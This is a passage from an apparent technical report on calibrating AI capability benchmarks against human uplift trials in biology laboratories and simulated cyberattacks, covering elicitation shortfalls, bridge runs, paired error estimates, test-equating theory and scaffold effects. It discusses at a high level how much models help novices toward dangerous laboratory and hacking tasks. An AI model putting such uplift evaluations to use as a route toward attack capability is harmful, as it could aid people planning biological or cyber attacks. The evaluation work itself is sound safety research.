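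The trial used models from 2024 and paid each participant £2.25 to assess someone else's symptoms. A person planning an attack would presumably try harder. Knowing more about the subject may also help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without it. But these cases were different from the trial's, and knowledge isn't always enough. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

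### Poor elicitation or missing physical skill

Hong and colleagues did not determine how much of the gap between benchmark and laboratory results comes from poor elicitation and how much from physical skills the benchmarks did not test, and these two explanations lead to different expectations.

| Comparison | If poor elicitation is the cause | If missing physical skill is the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
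| Assisted novices and models alone, on a computer | Novices score lower | No reason for a gap | Novices often score lower |
| More and less skilled users, in the laboratory | Skilled users succeed more often | Little difference | Unknown, since only the amount of use was on record |
| Hands-on tasks and planning tasks | Help wherever good questions are easy to ask | Help mainly with planning | Clearest help on a hands-on task |
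| Sources that participants found most useful | No clear expectation | Demonstrations | YouTube, in both groups |

The first row shows that novices elicited the model poorly, leaving up to about a logit of its capability unused on biology questions that involve no physical work. There is no obvious reason they would prompt better in a laboratory.

The third row is a problem for a simple version of the physical explanation. Cell culture depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet it was the task on which the models seemed to help most. In the model group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059). The internet group also succeeded much more often than the researchers had expected, so the physical skill was easier to pick up than they had assumed.

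In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents from a list. Those with models submitted their first request sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else. Poor manual skill can't explain the wrong requests, because participants made them before touching any equipment. The transcripts show that models often gave wrong sequences and reagents.

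A third explanation is that the models were worse at this task than their benchmark scores implied. LAB-Bench tests cloning with multiple-choice questions, which include the correct answer among the options, whereas in the trial the model had to produce the answer itself. But the same models might have got the sequences right with better prompts or with software for handling DNA sequences. The transcripts alone can't settle this, because they don't show how the models would have replied to better prompts.

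There is still good evidence that lack of physical skill held participants back. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, and a video can show how to hold a pipette in a way that text can't. People with models also lost confidence in them between week 2 and week 8, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Most participants in both groups failed the core sequence, which suggests obstacles that better advice from a chatbot wouldn't have removed.

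In a rough comparison of the two biology studies, model access improved novices' performance on computer tasks by 1.4 logits, even though they used the models imperfectly. In the laboratory, the pooled estimate of a 1.42-fold improvement equals about 0.4 or 0.5 logits for a task that 10% to 25% of people complete without a model. The benefit was therefore about one logit smaller in the laboratory. Poor elicitation reduced the benefit on the computer tasks by between zero and about one logit, depending on the benchmark. On these numbers, both explanations matter, and it isn't clear which matters more.

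This arithmetic should carry little weight, because the two studies had different participants, tasks and models. The two benefits could also be equal, since the upper end of the laboratory estimate, 2.62-fold, corresponds to at least 1.2 logits, which is within the interval for the computer tasks. "The laboratory" here includes hands-on work and everything else that changed between the studies, such as working for eight weeks instead of a few hours.

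### Trial arms that would separate them

To measure how much each cause contributes to the gap, a trial would have to vary access to models, who asks the questions, and who does the physical work. The table shows four possible arms with invented success rates.

| Who gets the advice | Who does the laboratory work | Success | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice asks the model | Novice | 15% | |
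| Skilled prompter asks the model | Novice | 30% | 0.9 logits, from elicitation |
| Specialists supply checked instructions | Novice | 40% | 0.4 logits, from errors the model still makes |
| Specialists supply checked instructions | Trained technician | 80% | 1.8 logits, from physical skill |

The skilled prompter should know a lot about language models and little about biology. A biologist in that role would correct the model's mistakes, so the second arm's results would reflect the biologist's own knowledge.

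These gains also depend on the order of the rows. Good advice may be useless to someone who contaminates every sample, so the second arm could show almost no gain even if the novices had prompted very badly. A fifth arm could test for this by having technicians follow the advice that novices got from the model. If technicians do much better with the skilled prompter's advice than with the novices' advice, while novices do equally badly with both, then elicitation matters only when the person following the advice has the physical skill to carry it out.

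The obvious objection is that such a trial would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of telling a 15% success rate from a 30% one, a trial needs about 120 people per arm, and the largest so far had 77. Five arms would need about 600 people and another eight weeks of laboratory time for each person. Hong and colleagues counted the steps people completed as well as final successes. Doing the same would somewhat reduce the number of people needed, because partial progress is more common than success.

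A cheaper option is to measure each participant's skill at elicitation before the laboratory work starts. The researchers could give everyone a set of computer-based biology questions to answer with the model's help, and run the model alone on the same questions. The difference between the two scores directly measures how much of the model's capability that person leaves unused, and is far more informative than a token count. If participants who left little unused did no better in the laboratory than those who left a lot, poor elicitation probably would not explain the laboratory results.

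This design is weak because people who prompt well may also have other abilities that help them succeed. In the internet group, which had no model, participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The researchers would need to adjust for such abilities in the analysis, or randomly assign half of the model group to 40 hours of prompting lessons and the rest to four.

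### What uplift researchers worry about

Many problems with these trials are never published. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The interviewees had run or were running uplift studies, some of which will stay unpublished for security or commercial reasons. Hong, a co-author, also co-led the laboratory trial.

Several of the worries concern the user. One interviewee at an AI company expected a complete novice to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Paskov and colleagues point out that differences in skill cause two problems. If participants are less skilled than the people the safety claim is about, the result doesn't apply to those people. If one group in a trial happens to be more skilled than another, the difference can be mistaken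 for an effect of the model.

The three trials above differ in most of the conditions that would affect how well people elicit.

| Condition | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 laboratory novices | 57 biology novices | 1,298 UK adults |
| Practice with models | Four-hour course for all | Varied, and some had tested models before | Varied |
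| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | 90 minutes to 13 hours per task | Two short scenarios at most |
| Choice of model | Free, among three companies | Free, among several models | One assigned model |
| Pay | Hourly, with a bonus for finishing | Hourly | £2.25 in total |
| Model alone on the same tasks | Not possible | Yes | Yes |

The model can also change during a trial. One researcher planning a cybersecurity study found that what was supposedly the same model refused more and more requests, and could no longer get the earlier version. Over a three-month trial, such unannounced updates combine results from several models, as free switching between models did in the laboratory trial. The interviewees wanted companies to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study.

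Control groups are another concern, because people in them can easily use a chatbot when they aren't supposed to. Hong and colleagues blocked access on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools. Such use distorts a calibration that predicts uplift, but not one that predicts the success rate of assisted people, since that doesn't use the control group. For example, suppose 20% of people succeed with a model and 10% without, so the true uplift ratio is 2. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model, the group's success rate rises to 12.5% and the measured ratio falls to 1.6.

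Participants also know whether they have a model, which could change how hard they try. In the laboratory trial, the two groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is mildly reassuring.

Combining trials from different years creates a less visible problem, because users improve at the same time as the models do. One interviewee said that people often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use the same model after several more years of practice. Suppose a new model is 1 logit more capable than the last one, and participants in a trial held a year later lose 1 logit through poor prompting, where the earlier participants lost 1.5. With b = 1, the anchor result rises by 1.5 logits, of which 0.5 comes from better prompting, and the fitted slope is 1.5 when it should be 1.

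Training every group of participants to the same standard would help, provided the researchers test that the training worked. The interviewees also suggested recruiting people by their skill with AI, or measuring that skill and adjusting the results for it. One proposed using AI agents in place of participants in pilot studies, to find badly designed tasks before real people attempt them. Paskov and colleagues accept this only as a supplement to human trials, and the results from simulated patients in the medical study support that caution.

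## Rerunning tests under matched conditions

When the record of conditions shows a mismatch, the evaluator can often remove it by rerunning one of the tests. Which test to rerun depends on the safety claim and on cost, which differs enormously between simulated attacks and trials with people.

### Choosing which test to rerun

Rerunning the proxy benchmark under the anchor study's conditions is usually the cheapest choice. If the anchor study used a plain ReAct loop, evaluators rerun the benchmark on every model in the calibration with the same loop and limits. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag exercises cost about $3,600 per model, or $18,000 for five models. The new calibration predicts what another anchor study of the same kind would find, provided that evaluators also test new models under those conditions. It supports a safety claim only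 if the anchor study elicited as much capability from the models as the target conditions would.

Rerunning both tests under the target conditions removes both shortfalls, so the calibration supports the safety claim directly. This can be cheap for a simulated network. A run of The Last Ones costs about $80, so ten runs cost about $800 per model, which is less than rerunning the exercises. AISI has already paid to build the network, which was most of the expense. A laboratory trial would need new recruits and could cost millions again, so evaluators of biological risk will rarely be able to rerun one.

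Evaluators can also run the proxy over a range of budgets and use the score at the budget that matches the anchor. This helps when the anchor studies had different limits, say 10 million tokens for one model and 100 million for another. One set of long benchmark runs gives a success curve for each model, and the analyst reads each model's score at the limit used in its own anchor study. The calibration then supports the same kind of claim as if the proxy had been rerun under the anchor's conditions. This works for limits on tokens, time and attempts, but it can't correct for differences in scaffold or web browser access.

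Estimating a model's score under a small token budget from a longer run also assumes that the model would have behaved the same way under the small budget. In *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex*, METR (2026) told agents how many tokens they had left, and it warns that an agent running short might rush to submit its solutions. An agent with 100 million tokens has no reason to hurry at 10 million, so its score at that point in the run may be lower than it would be under a real 10-million-token cap.

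The analyst should choose the matching rule before looking at the fit. With three anchored models and a dozen possible budgets, one budget may put the points almost on a straight line by chance.

### Why two weak tests can agree

Suppose the scaffold in both tests stops any command after 30 seconds. Cracking a password can take hours, so every model fails at that step in the exercises and in the simulated attack. The two sets of scores agree well, and the calibration correctly predicts how the next model will do in the same setup. But an attacker would raise the time limit, so both tests can understate what a model could do in a real attack.

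Matching conditions can make the two shortfalls equal but leave both large. To find out how large they are, evaluators have to rerun the tests under more generous conditions and see whether the scores rise. METR did this for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because the model's score had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens. Raising the budget to 32 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon, so METR concluded that the token budget probably wasn't a big factor. The same check would not show the effect of the 30-second limit, because extra tokens don't give a command more time to run. Evaluators need to check tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning separately.

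### Matching tasks of different lengths

A skilled person needs about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and models get 100 million tokens. At least three token budgets are defensible for an exercise that takes a person two hours.

| Matching rule | Budget for the two-hour exercise | Attacker it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 100 million | One with a fixed sum to spend on any task |
| Equal tokens per hour of human work | 10 million | One who weighs the model's cost against a person's wages |
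| Equal position on the success curve | Whatever leaves the model as far below its plateau as in the attack | One who keeps paying while extra tokens help |

Giving both tasks the same number of tokens is the easiest rule to verify, but it can give the short proxy task far more than it needs while cutting off the long anchor task. Giving them equal tokens per hour of human work corrects this if the need for tokens grows in proportion to task length. At the low end of AISI's estimates, though, a task a tenth as long needs a fifth of the tokens. If the anchor gets 100 million tokens, a proxy a tenth as long should therefore get 20 million, but the proportional rule would give it only 10 million. If a model scores the same on the proxy with either budget, the choice between them doesn't matter.

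Giving each run the same token budget is also a poor way to match conditions when the scaffolds differ. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between scaffolds running the same model, although pass rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points. The same token cap could therefore stop one scaffold on most tasks and never affect another.

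A calibration needs equal losses on the two tests, and equal position comes closest to providing them. The analyst should measure the distance from the plateau in logits, because a rule such as "90% of the plateau score" produces unequal losses. It takes a model from 60% to 54%, a loss of 0.25 logits, but takes a stronger model from 95% to 85.5%, a loss of 1.17. Finding the plateau also requires long runs on both tests, and a bad scaffold can make a curve level off too early.

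### A worked bridge run

If rerunning every model is too expensive, evaluators can measure the effect of the changed conditions on a few of them. In these extra runs, called bridge runs, each model repeats the same tasks under a second set of conditions. Changing all the conditions at once gives the total shift, which is enough to correct a score. Changing them one at a time also shows which conditions matter.

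Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks under light elicitation (a bare scaffold and a small token budget) and 62 under full elicitation (a tuned scaffold and a large budget). The shift is

ln(0.62 / 0.38) − ln(0.40 / 0.60) = 0.49 + 0.41 = 0.90 logits

If the two runs are treated as independent, its standard error comes from the numbers of solved and failed tasks in each run:

√(1/40 + 1/60 + 1/62 + 1/38) = 0.29

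The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.33 to 1.46 logits. A shift in that range would raise a predicted success rate of 20% to between 26% and 52%, so the interval is too wide for many decisions.

### Why pairing by task helps

Both runs used the same tasks, and tasks that are hard under light elicitation tend to stay hard under full elicitation. Suppose the outcomes were as follows.

| | Solved under full | Failed under full |
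|---|---|---|
| Solved under light | 36 | 4 |
| Failed under light | 26 | 34 |

If the runs were unrelated, the model would have solved about 25 tasks both times (0.40 × 0.62 × 100). It solved 36. The difference, 0.36 − 0.248 = 0.112, is the covariance between the two runs, and it reduces the squared standard error:

SE² = 0.0841 − 2 × 0.112 / (100 × 0.24 × 0.2356) = 0.0445

Here 0.24 and 0.2356 are p(1 − p) for the two success rates. The standard error falls from 0.29 to 0.21, and the interval narrows to 0.48–1.31 logits. Getting the same precision from unrelated sets of tasks would take about 190 tasks in each run.

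Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends it whenever two sets of scores share questions. An analyst can't calculate the covariance from the two totals alone, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb. On many benchmarks, the variance of a paired difference is about the same as the variance of one score, which is half the unpaired variance. That rule also gives about 0.21 here. Wang compared different models, so the rule is only a rough guide for one model under two sets of conditions.

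Statistical software for paired data often reports ln(26/4) = 1.87 logits, which uses only the 30 tasks whose outcome changed and estimates the effect on a single task. The total score shifts less because it averages over tasks that are easy or hopeless under either condition. A calibration uses total scores, so the right correction is 0.90 logits.

Repeated attempts reduce the error further, because some of it comes from luck in single runs. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models need to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing and by 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated attempts lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Related tasks increase the error, since ten exercises that involve attacking the same program provide less information than ten separate ones. On one reading test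 with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

Suppose a model solves 1 task of 100 under light elicitation and 3 under full elicitation. The estimated shift is 1.12 logits, but its unpaired standard error is 1.16, so the rough interval runs from −1.2 to 3.4. One more lucky success in the light run would cut the estimate to 0.42. If the light run had no successes, its logit would be minus infinity and the shift could not be estimated. The same problems occur near 100%, where a few faulty tasks can also hide an improvement.

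Evaluators should therefore bridge on tasks of medium difficulty for the model. It is safer to choose these using human completion times or other models' results. Evaluators shouldn't choose tasks based on which ones the model failed in the light run, because some of those failures were bad luck, and the model would do better on them the second time even under identical conditions.

### How far a few bridge runs reach

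In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) describes a bridge run from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. Five models attempted the same tasks on both. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. The confidence intervals, 49 to 171 and 39 to 150, largely overlap, but in a paired test across tasks, o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, as did GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 56 minutes on Vivaria and 59 on Inspect, so an evaluator who had tested only that model would have concluded that the software made no difference.

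METR repeated the comparison with three of the models on a larger set of tasks, and this time o3's horizons were 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. The size of the gap may depend on the tasks, or the earlier gap may have been partly due to chance. Either way, a correction for o3 based on the old tasks would have been wrong for the new ones.

METR's study of Claude Code and Codex was also a bridge run, with equal token budgets for each model's two scaffolds. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop. GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in Codex in about 85% of the resampled datasets, which is not a significant difference. Triframe is a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and rates them. METR read transcripts from tasks where the companies' own tools had done much worse and found that the scorer had rejected some correct answers because of stray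 spaces or line breaks. Repairing only these failures favours Codex and Claude Code, but they still didn't come out ahead. A calibration should still include the estimated difference and its interval, because the true shift may not be zero.

Even several bridge runs can't show that one shift applies to every model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's old and new time horizons for seven models. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old would have had a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, because the oldest models' horizons had fallen and the newer ones' had risen. The new version changed the tasks as well as the software, so this comparison doesn't isolate elicitation. With seven models, Costa could reliably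 detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models with the same spread and noise, although choosing models from across the capability range could reduce that number.

### What educational testing requires

Educational testers have a century of experience in converting scores between tests. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reserves the word "equating" for conversions that make two scores interchangeable for any purpose. This has strict requirements:

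- Both tests measure the same thing.
- Both use the same conditions, including instructions, timing, scoring and permitted aids.
- Both are highly and equally reliable.
- At any given level of ability, it makes no difference which test a person takes.
- The conversion is the same in every subgroup.
- Converting a score and then converting it back returns the original score.

Adding 0.90 logits to a light score does not meet this standard because the test conditions differ. Scaffolds also affect some model families more than others, so a conversion based on Claude models may not hold for Gemini. Moses allows scores from tests with different conditions to be linked, but they are not interchangeable, and the link becomes less trustworthy as the conditions differ more. An adjusted score is therefore an estimate with its own margin of error.

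A calibration from a benchmark to an anchor study is an even weaker link, because the two tests measure different things. Moses would call it a prediction. Predictions work best for test takers like those who supplied the data. They can become unstable when testers apply them to other groups or over time, and new AI models always come later than the models used for the calibration.

A bridge run follows what testers call the single-group design, in which one group takes both tests. Practice and fatigue can distort people's results on the second test, so testers may have half the group take the tests in reverse order. This problem mostly doesn't arise with models because each run starts with no memory of the last.

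In the common-item design, two groups take different tests but also answer a shared set of questions. Their scores on the shared questions show how much the groups differ in ability, which lets testers separate that from any difference in difficulty between the tests. An evaluator could use this design if old models had only light scores and new models only full scores, as long as both had also done some representative tasks under identical conditions.

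Those shared tasks have to work in the same way for both groups. When the US national school assessment, NAEP, moved from paper to tablets, its staff did not expect the old questions to work the same way on a screen, so they ruled them out as common items and relied on randomly equivalent samples of pupils instead. In its 2024 bridge study, NAEP gave an identical test on two kinds of device and again planned to link the scores through random groups if the device affected them. A hacking exercise similarly cannot serve as a common item if one group has a browser and the other does not.

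Evaluators have no population of models to sample at random, but they can give both tests to the same models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models this way, as "common persons" that link separate subsets of a benchmark's questions.

An evaluator who wants to change scaffolds could copy what NCES, the agency in charge of NAEP, did in 2017. It linked that year's paper results to the 2015 results through shared questions, then linked the 2017 paper and digital results through equivalent groups of pupils. The evaluator would similarly run the current generation of models on both the old and new scaffolds. The old-scaffold scores would continue the existing series, and the paired runs would show how to convert scores from one scaffold to the other.

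### Retired models

A bridge run is impossible once nobody outside the company can use the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in papers and found that 41.6% were of models with retirement dates within two years of publication. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used GPT-5 for part of the study. OpenAI is due to retire the base version of GPT-5 in December 2026, so anyone who wants to compare new benchmark runs with that trial has to do them before then or get OpenAI's help.

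METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for its new version, partly because some were no longer available. It had run the new tasks on two other models before they became unavailable, but with the old software. METR can't rerun those tests to find out how much the software affected their scores.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that when a model is retired, researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. The company has committed to preserving the weights, so it could still do a bridge run itself or let outsiders do one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which stayed available to paying users after its retirement in January 2026.

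Retiring a model can also prevent researchers from explaining an old failure. Ten of the fifteen models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) were no longer available by July 2026. An earlier version of the study described DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models as inaccessible. The researchers later suspected that these models had reasoned past a deadline, but couldn't reproduce the failure, partly because the models had been retired. They advise evaluators to keep the raw output of every run and date every measurement.

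With the raw outputs, an analyst can rescore old runs or work out the results at smaller budgets, but can't tell what a larger budget or a better scaffold would have achieved. Bridge runs are therefore best done during the anchor study, starting with the most generous conditions if money is short.

### Changed safeguards

A model can start refusing more requests without a change of name. Suppose a model solved 40 of 100 tasks under light elicitation last year and solves 52 under full elicitation today. The apparent shift is 0.49 logits. But suppose evaluators repeat the light run today and the model solves only 31 tasks because it now refuses some of them. The shift between the two current runs is then 0.88 logits. Evaluators should therefore run both conditions within a few days of each other instead of comparing a new run with an archived one. The fall from 40 to 31 also shows that the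 model has changed, so the old anchor result no longer describes what users can get from it today. Evaluators could restore the old conditions only if the company supplied the earlier safeguards.

### Finished trials with people

A trial's organisers can make the benchmark a closer proxy for the trial by having comparable users take it with the model's help. They can't rerun the trial itself with the same people, who are no longer beginners. For Hong and colleagues' trial, this would mean recruiting people with equally little laboratory experience, giving them the same four-hour course on language models, and offering them the same models in the same kind of chat window. The calibration would then pair benchmark and laboratory results that both come from novices using a model.

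A panel of sixty people, each answering ten questions at half an hour per question, would need 300 hours, compared with almost 24,000 scheduled for the laboratory trial. If the panel scored 45% and answers by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.14 logits. Treating the 600 answers as independent would understate it as 0.08.

Such a calibration supports claims about novices with chat access, but every new model needs its own panel, which makes the proxy somewhat more expensive. One panel can test several models if different people start with different models, because participants will get better at prompting as they go. The method also assumes that bad prompting reduces performance on written questions about as much as it does in the laboratory, where people can ask follow-up questions for weeks. The panel can't use models that have been retired, so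 organisers should recruit it while the trial is still running.

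## Modelling elicitation as a covariate

When evaluators can't rerun either test, an analyst can leave the mismatch in the data and try to estimate its effect. The standard method is to add elicitation to the calibration as a covariate, an extra explanatory variable in the regression:

y = a + b·x + c·E_y + d·E_x

As before, x is the proxy score and y is the anchor result, both in logits. E_x and E_y describe the elicitation in the proxy run and the anchor study. In the simplest coding, each is 1 if the test met the target conditions and 0 if elicitation was light.

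### What the coefficients mean

The slope b is the rise in the anchor result for each extra logit on the benchmark, with the conditions of both tests held fixed. The coefficient c is the number of logits an anchor result gains when elicitation goes from light to full. The coefficient d is normally negative, because a given benchmark score indicates less capability if reaching it took more elicitation. In the shortfall model, if light elicitation lowers a model's benchmark score by g logits, then d = −b·g.

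Suppose light elicitation costs 1 logit in the anchor study and 0.8 on the benchmark, and the true relation is still y = −3 + θ. The regression is then

y = −3.2 + x + E_y − 0.8·E_x

To predict at the target conditions, the analyst sets E_y to 1 and sets E_x to match the new model's benchmark run. For a model that scores x = 2 with full elicitation, the prediction is −1 logit, or 27%. For the same score with light elicitation, it is −0.2 logits, or 45%. Always setting both covariates to 1 would give 27% in both cases.

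The analyst can estimate c only if the anchor studies differed in elicitation. If they all used light elicitation, E_y is the same for every model and its effect cannot be separated from the intercept. If each model's elicitation was the same in both tests, the analyst can estimate c + d but not c and d separately. The sum is enough to predict a new model's study result from a fully elicited benchmark score, but not from a lightly elicited one.

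The regression has four coefficients, so the five models tested on The Last Ones would leave only one spare data point for checking how well it fits.

### Turning elicitation into a number

Categories such as "light" and "full" are easy to assign but can mean different things on different tests. Apollo Research's forecasts for low and high elicitation were 1.7 logits apart on SWE-bench Verified but only about half a logit apart on Cybench (55% and 66%). Apollo Research thought the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into that benchmark. "High" therefore meant the best published result, which depended on how many people had tried.

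Using the scaffold's name as the category doesn't fully solve this. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) lists three SWE-bench submissions that paired the same named scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on different dates. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 problems, so results within one category differed by almost one logit.

A token budget is easier to put on a numeric scale. The analyst can code it as log₁₀(cap / target cap), which is 0 at the target and −1 at a tenth of it, so c becomes the gain in logits per tenfold increase in the budget. This assumes that every tenfold increase adds the same number of logits, which is no longer true once a model's success curve has levelled off.

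The covariate should be the token cap, not the number of tokens the model used. Usage depends partly on the model's ability and the task's difficulty, so *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) treats reasoning length as an outcome to be explained alongside accuracy. If an analyst used token usage as the covariate, an efficient model that solved every task with few tokens would look poorly elicited, and the regression would predict a gain from better elicitation that the model could not make.

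Usage data can still show whether the cap affected the score. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) sorts each attempt into correct, incorrect or cut off by the cap. The probability of a correct answer within the cap is the probability of finishing times the probability that a finished answer is correct. Suppose 40% of attempts are correct, 55% are incorrect and 5% are unfinished. If each attempt ends with one answer and the model ignores the cap while working, a larger cap could raise the score to at most 45%, a gain of 0.2 logits.

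Engineer-weeks are the hardest to code. Early weeks usually help more than later ones, so log(1 + weeks) is more sensible than the raw number. But a week by an expert in the model is worth more than a week by someone new to it. Effort also tends to go where there are problems, so a model that needed ten weeks may simply have been awkward to set up.

With only a few anchors, the regression can include at most one of these measures. The record of conditions should show which part of elicitation differed most between the studies, and the analyst has to assume that the other parts had little effect.

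### Adding up models and scaffolds

Software benchmarks have enough data to test this kind of adjustment. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give every language model and every scaffold its own ability, and every task a difficulty:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit into a probability. The approach extends item response theory, which exam boards use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the covariate regression, each scaffold is a category with its own coefficient, which is the same for every language model.

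Ge and colleagues used public task-by-task results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark about making software run faster. Leaderboards rarely share model-scaffold pairs, but they often share a model or a scaffold, and these overlaps let the researchers put all four benchmarks on one scale.

They then tested the method on model-scaffold pairs left out of the training data, although each model and scaffold had appeared there in other pairs. The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

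| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on each task | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Additive model | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Standard method, fitted to all results including the unseen pairs | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The additive model closes at least 80% of the gap between the simple baseline and the best achievable score. This is a good result, but the scores in the table depend on the order of the predictions and would not change if every prediction were two logits too high.

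Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to calibration because it measures errors in level. For 30 unseen pairs on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 logits on average. A shift of that size on single tasks moves the total score by less, since some tasks are easy or too hard for any agent. Testing a pair on about ten random tasks gave an estimate as good as the initial prediction, and after about 40 tasks the initial prediction no longer helped. An analyst who can run 40 benchmark tasks with the scaffold in question should therefore do so.

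### A correlation of 0.974

Ge and colleagues also checked whether θ_model describes the language model itself. Terminal-Bench 2.0 includes runs of all the models in one scaffold, Terminus 2. Abilities estimated from those runs alone correlated at 0.974 with the θ_model values from the full data, which also includes runs in other scaffolds.

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because the full data include the Terminus 2 runs. With 38 language models and 112 pairs, each model was run with Terminus 2 and, on average, only two other scaffolds. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that having so few scaffolds per model may explain the very high correlation. The correlation shows that adding the other runs did not greatly change the models' relative ability estimates, but it would have been more convincing if the second set had excluded Terminus 2.

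The evidence for addition over other formulas is also thin. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the two abilities scored 0.939, while taking only the larger or only the smaller of the two scored 0.937. These formulas imply very different results for a strong model with a weak scaffold, yet their scores barely differed. A version that let some models depend more on their scaffold than others also scored 0.939.

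### Scaffolds with too little data

The additive model can't predict results for a scaffold that isn't in the data. This seriously limits its use in a safety claim, because a capable attacker may well build a new scaffold.

Many of the scaffolds in the data have weak ability estimates, because 46 of the 72 in the combined analysis appeared only once. Ge and colleagues found that a scaffold seen only once tended to get a high ability estimate if it was paired with a strong language model, and a low one if it was paired with a weak model. With a single pair, the method can't separate a good scaffold from a good match between scaffold and model.

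A fit can be close even when there is too little data. *Coding Agents Have Converged* fits the same kind of sum to 20 SWE-bench results from 10 scaffolds and 7 models. The fit explains 98.9% of the variance, but it has 16 coefficients, which leaves only four degrees of freedom, and a fit to random numbers would explain about 79% on average. Teams that worked harder may also have chosen better models or tuned their scaffolds to one model. If so, the scaffold coefficients include some of the effect of that effort.

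Ríos-García and colleagues avoided this problem by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. This crossed design prevents a scaffold from scoring well just because it was paired with the best model.

### When scaffolds help some models more than others

Adding model and scaffold abilities only works if a scaffold gives every model the same boost in logits. Starace's results on GAIA contradict this assumption, and Ge and colleagues warn that it may become less true as companies train models alongside their own scaffolds.

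Small experiments can exaggerate how much a scaffold favours one model over another. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one task ahead of Haiku 4.5 in three scaffolds and three tasks ahead in a fourth. The two extra tasks could be luck rather than a sign that the fourth scaffold suits Sonnet, because there were only 15 tasks and an exact repeat of one of Sonnet's runs changed its score by two.

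Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, have much more data, with almost 30,000 runs from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. (They count different reasoning settings as different models, so their results leave out that part of elicitation.) They estimate how similar the models' order would be under two different scaffolds. With many tasks, their measure approaches

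σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA)

where σ²_M is the variance between models and σ²_MA is the variance of the advantages that particular models get from particular scaffolds. If scaffolds helped all models equally, σ²_MA would be zero and the measure would be 1. It ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. The lowest estimate has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58, because most of these benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds.

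Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the models' ranking by at most about 0.1, because each new task would be run with the same few scaffolds. An analyst who doubts that scaffolds boost all models equally should add another scaffold before adding more tasks.

### Rankings survive better than levels

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested how well agents' scores and rankings on a full benchmark can be predicted from a subset of its tasks, including when the scaffold is new. When Ndzomga held out one agent at a time and used the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variance in scores, and the rank correlation was 0.95. When all the agents that used a particular scaffold were held out, the variance explained fell to 65%, but the rank correlation only fell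 to 0.92. On Online Mind2Web, the score predictions for new scaffolds were worse than always guessing the average, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

Ndzomga's result is compatible with Hardy and colleagues' finding that changing the scaffold can reorder the models almost completely on the same benchmark. Each of Ndzomga's agents used the same scaffold on the subset and on the full benchmark, so the result shows that a short test can rank agents whose scaffolds are fixed, but not that the better of two models in one scaffold will also be better in another.

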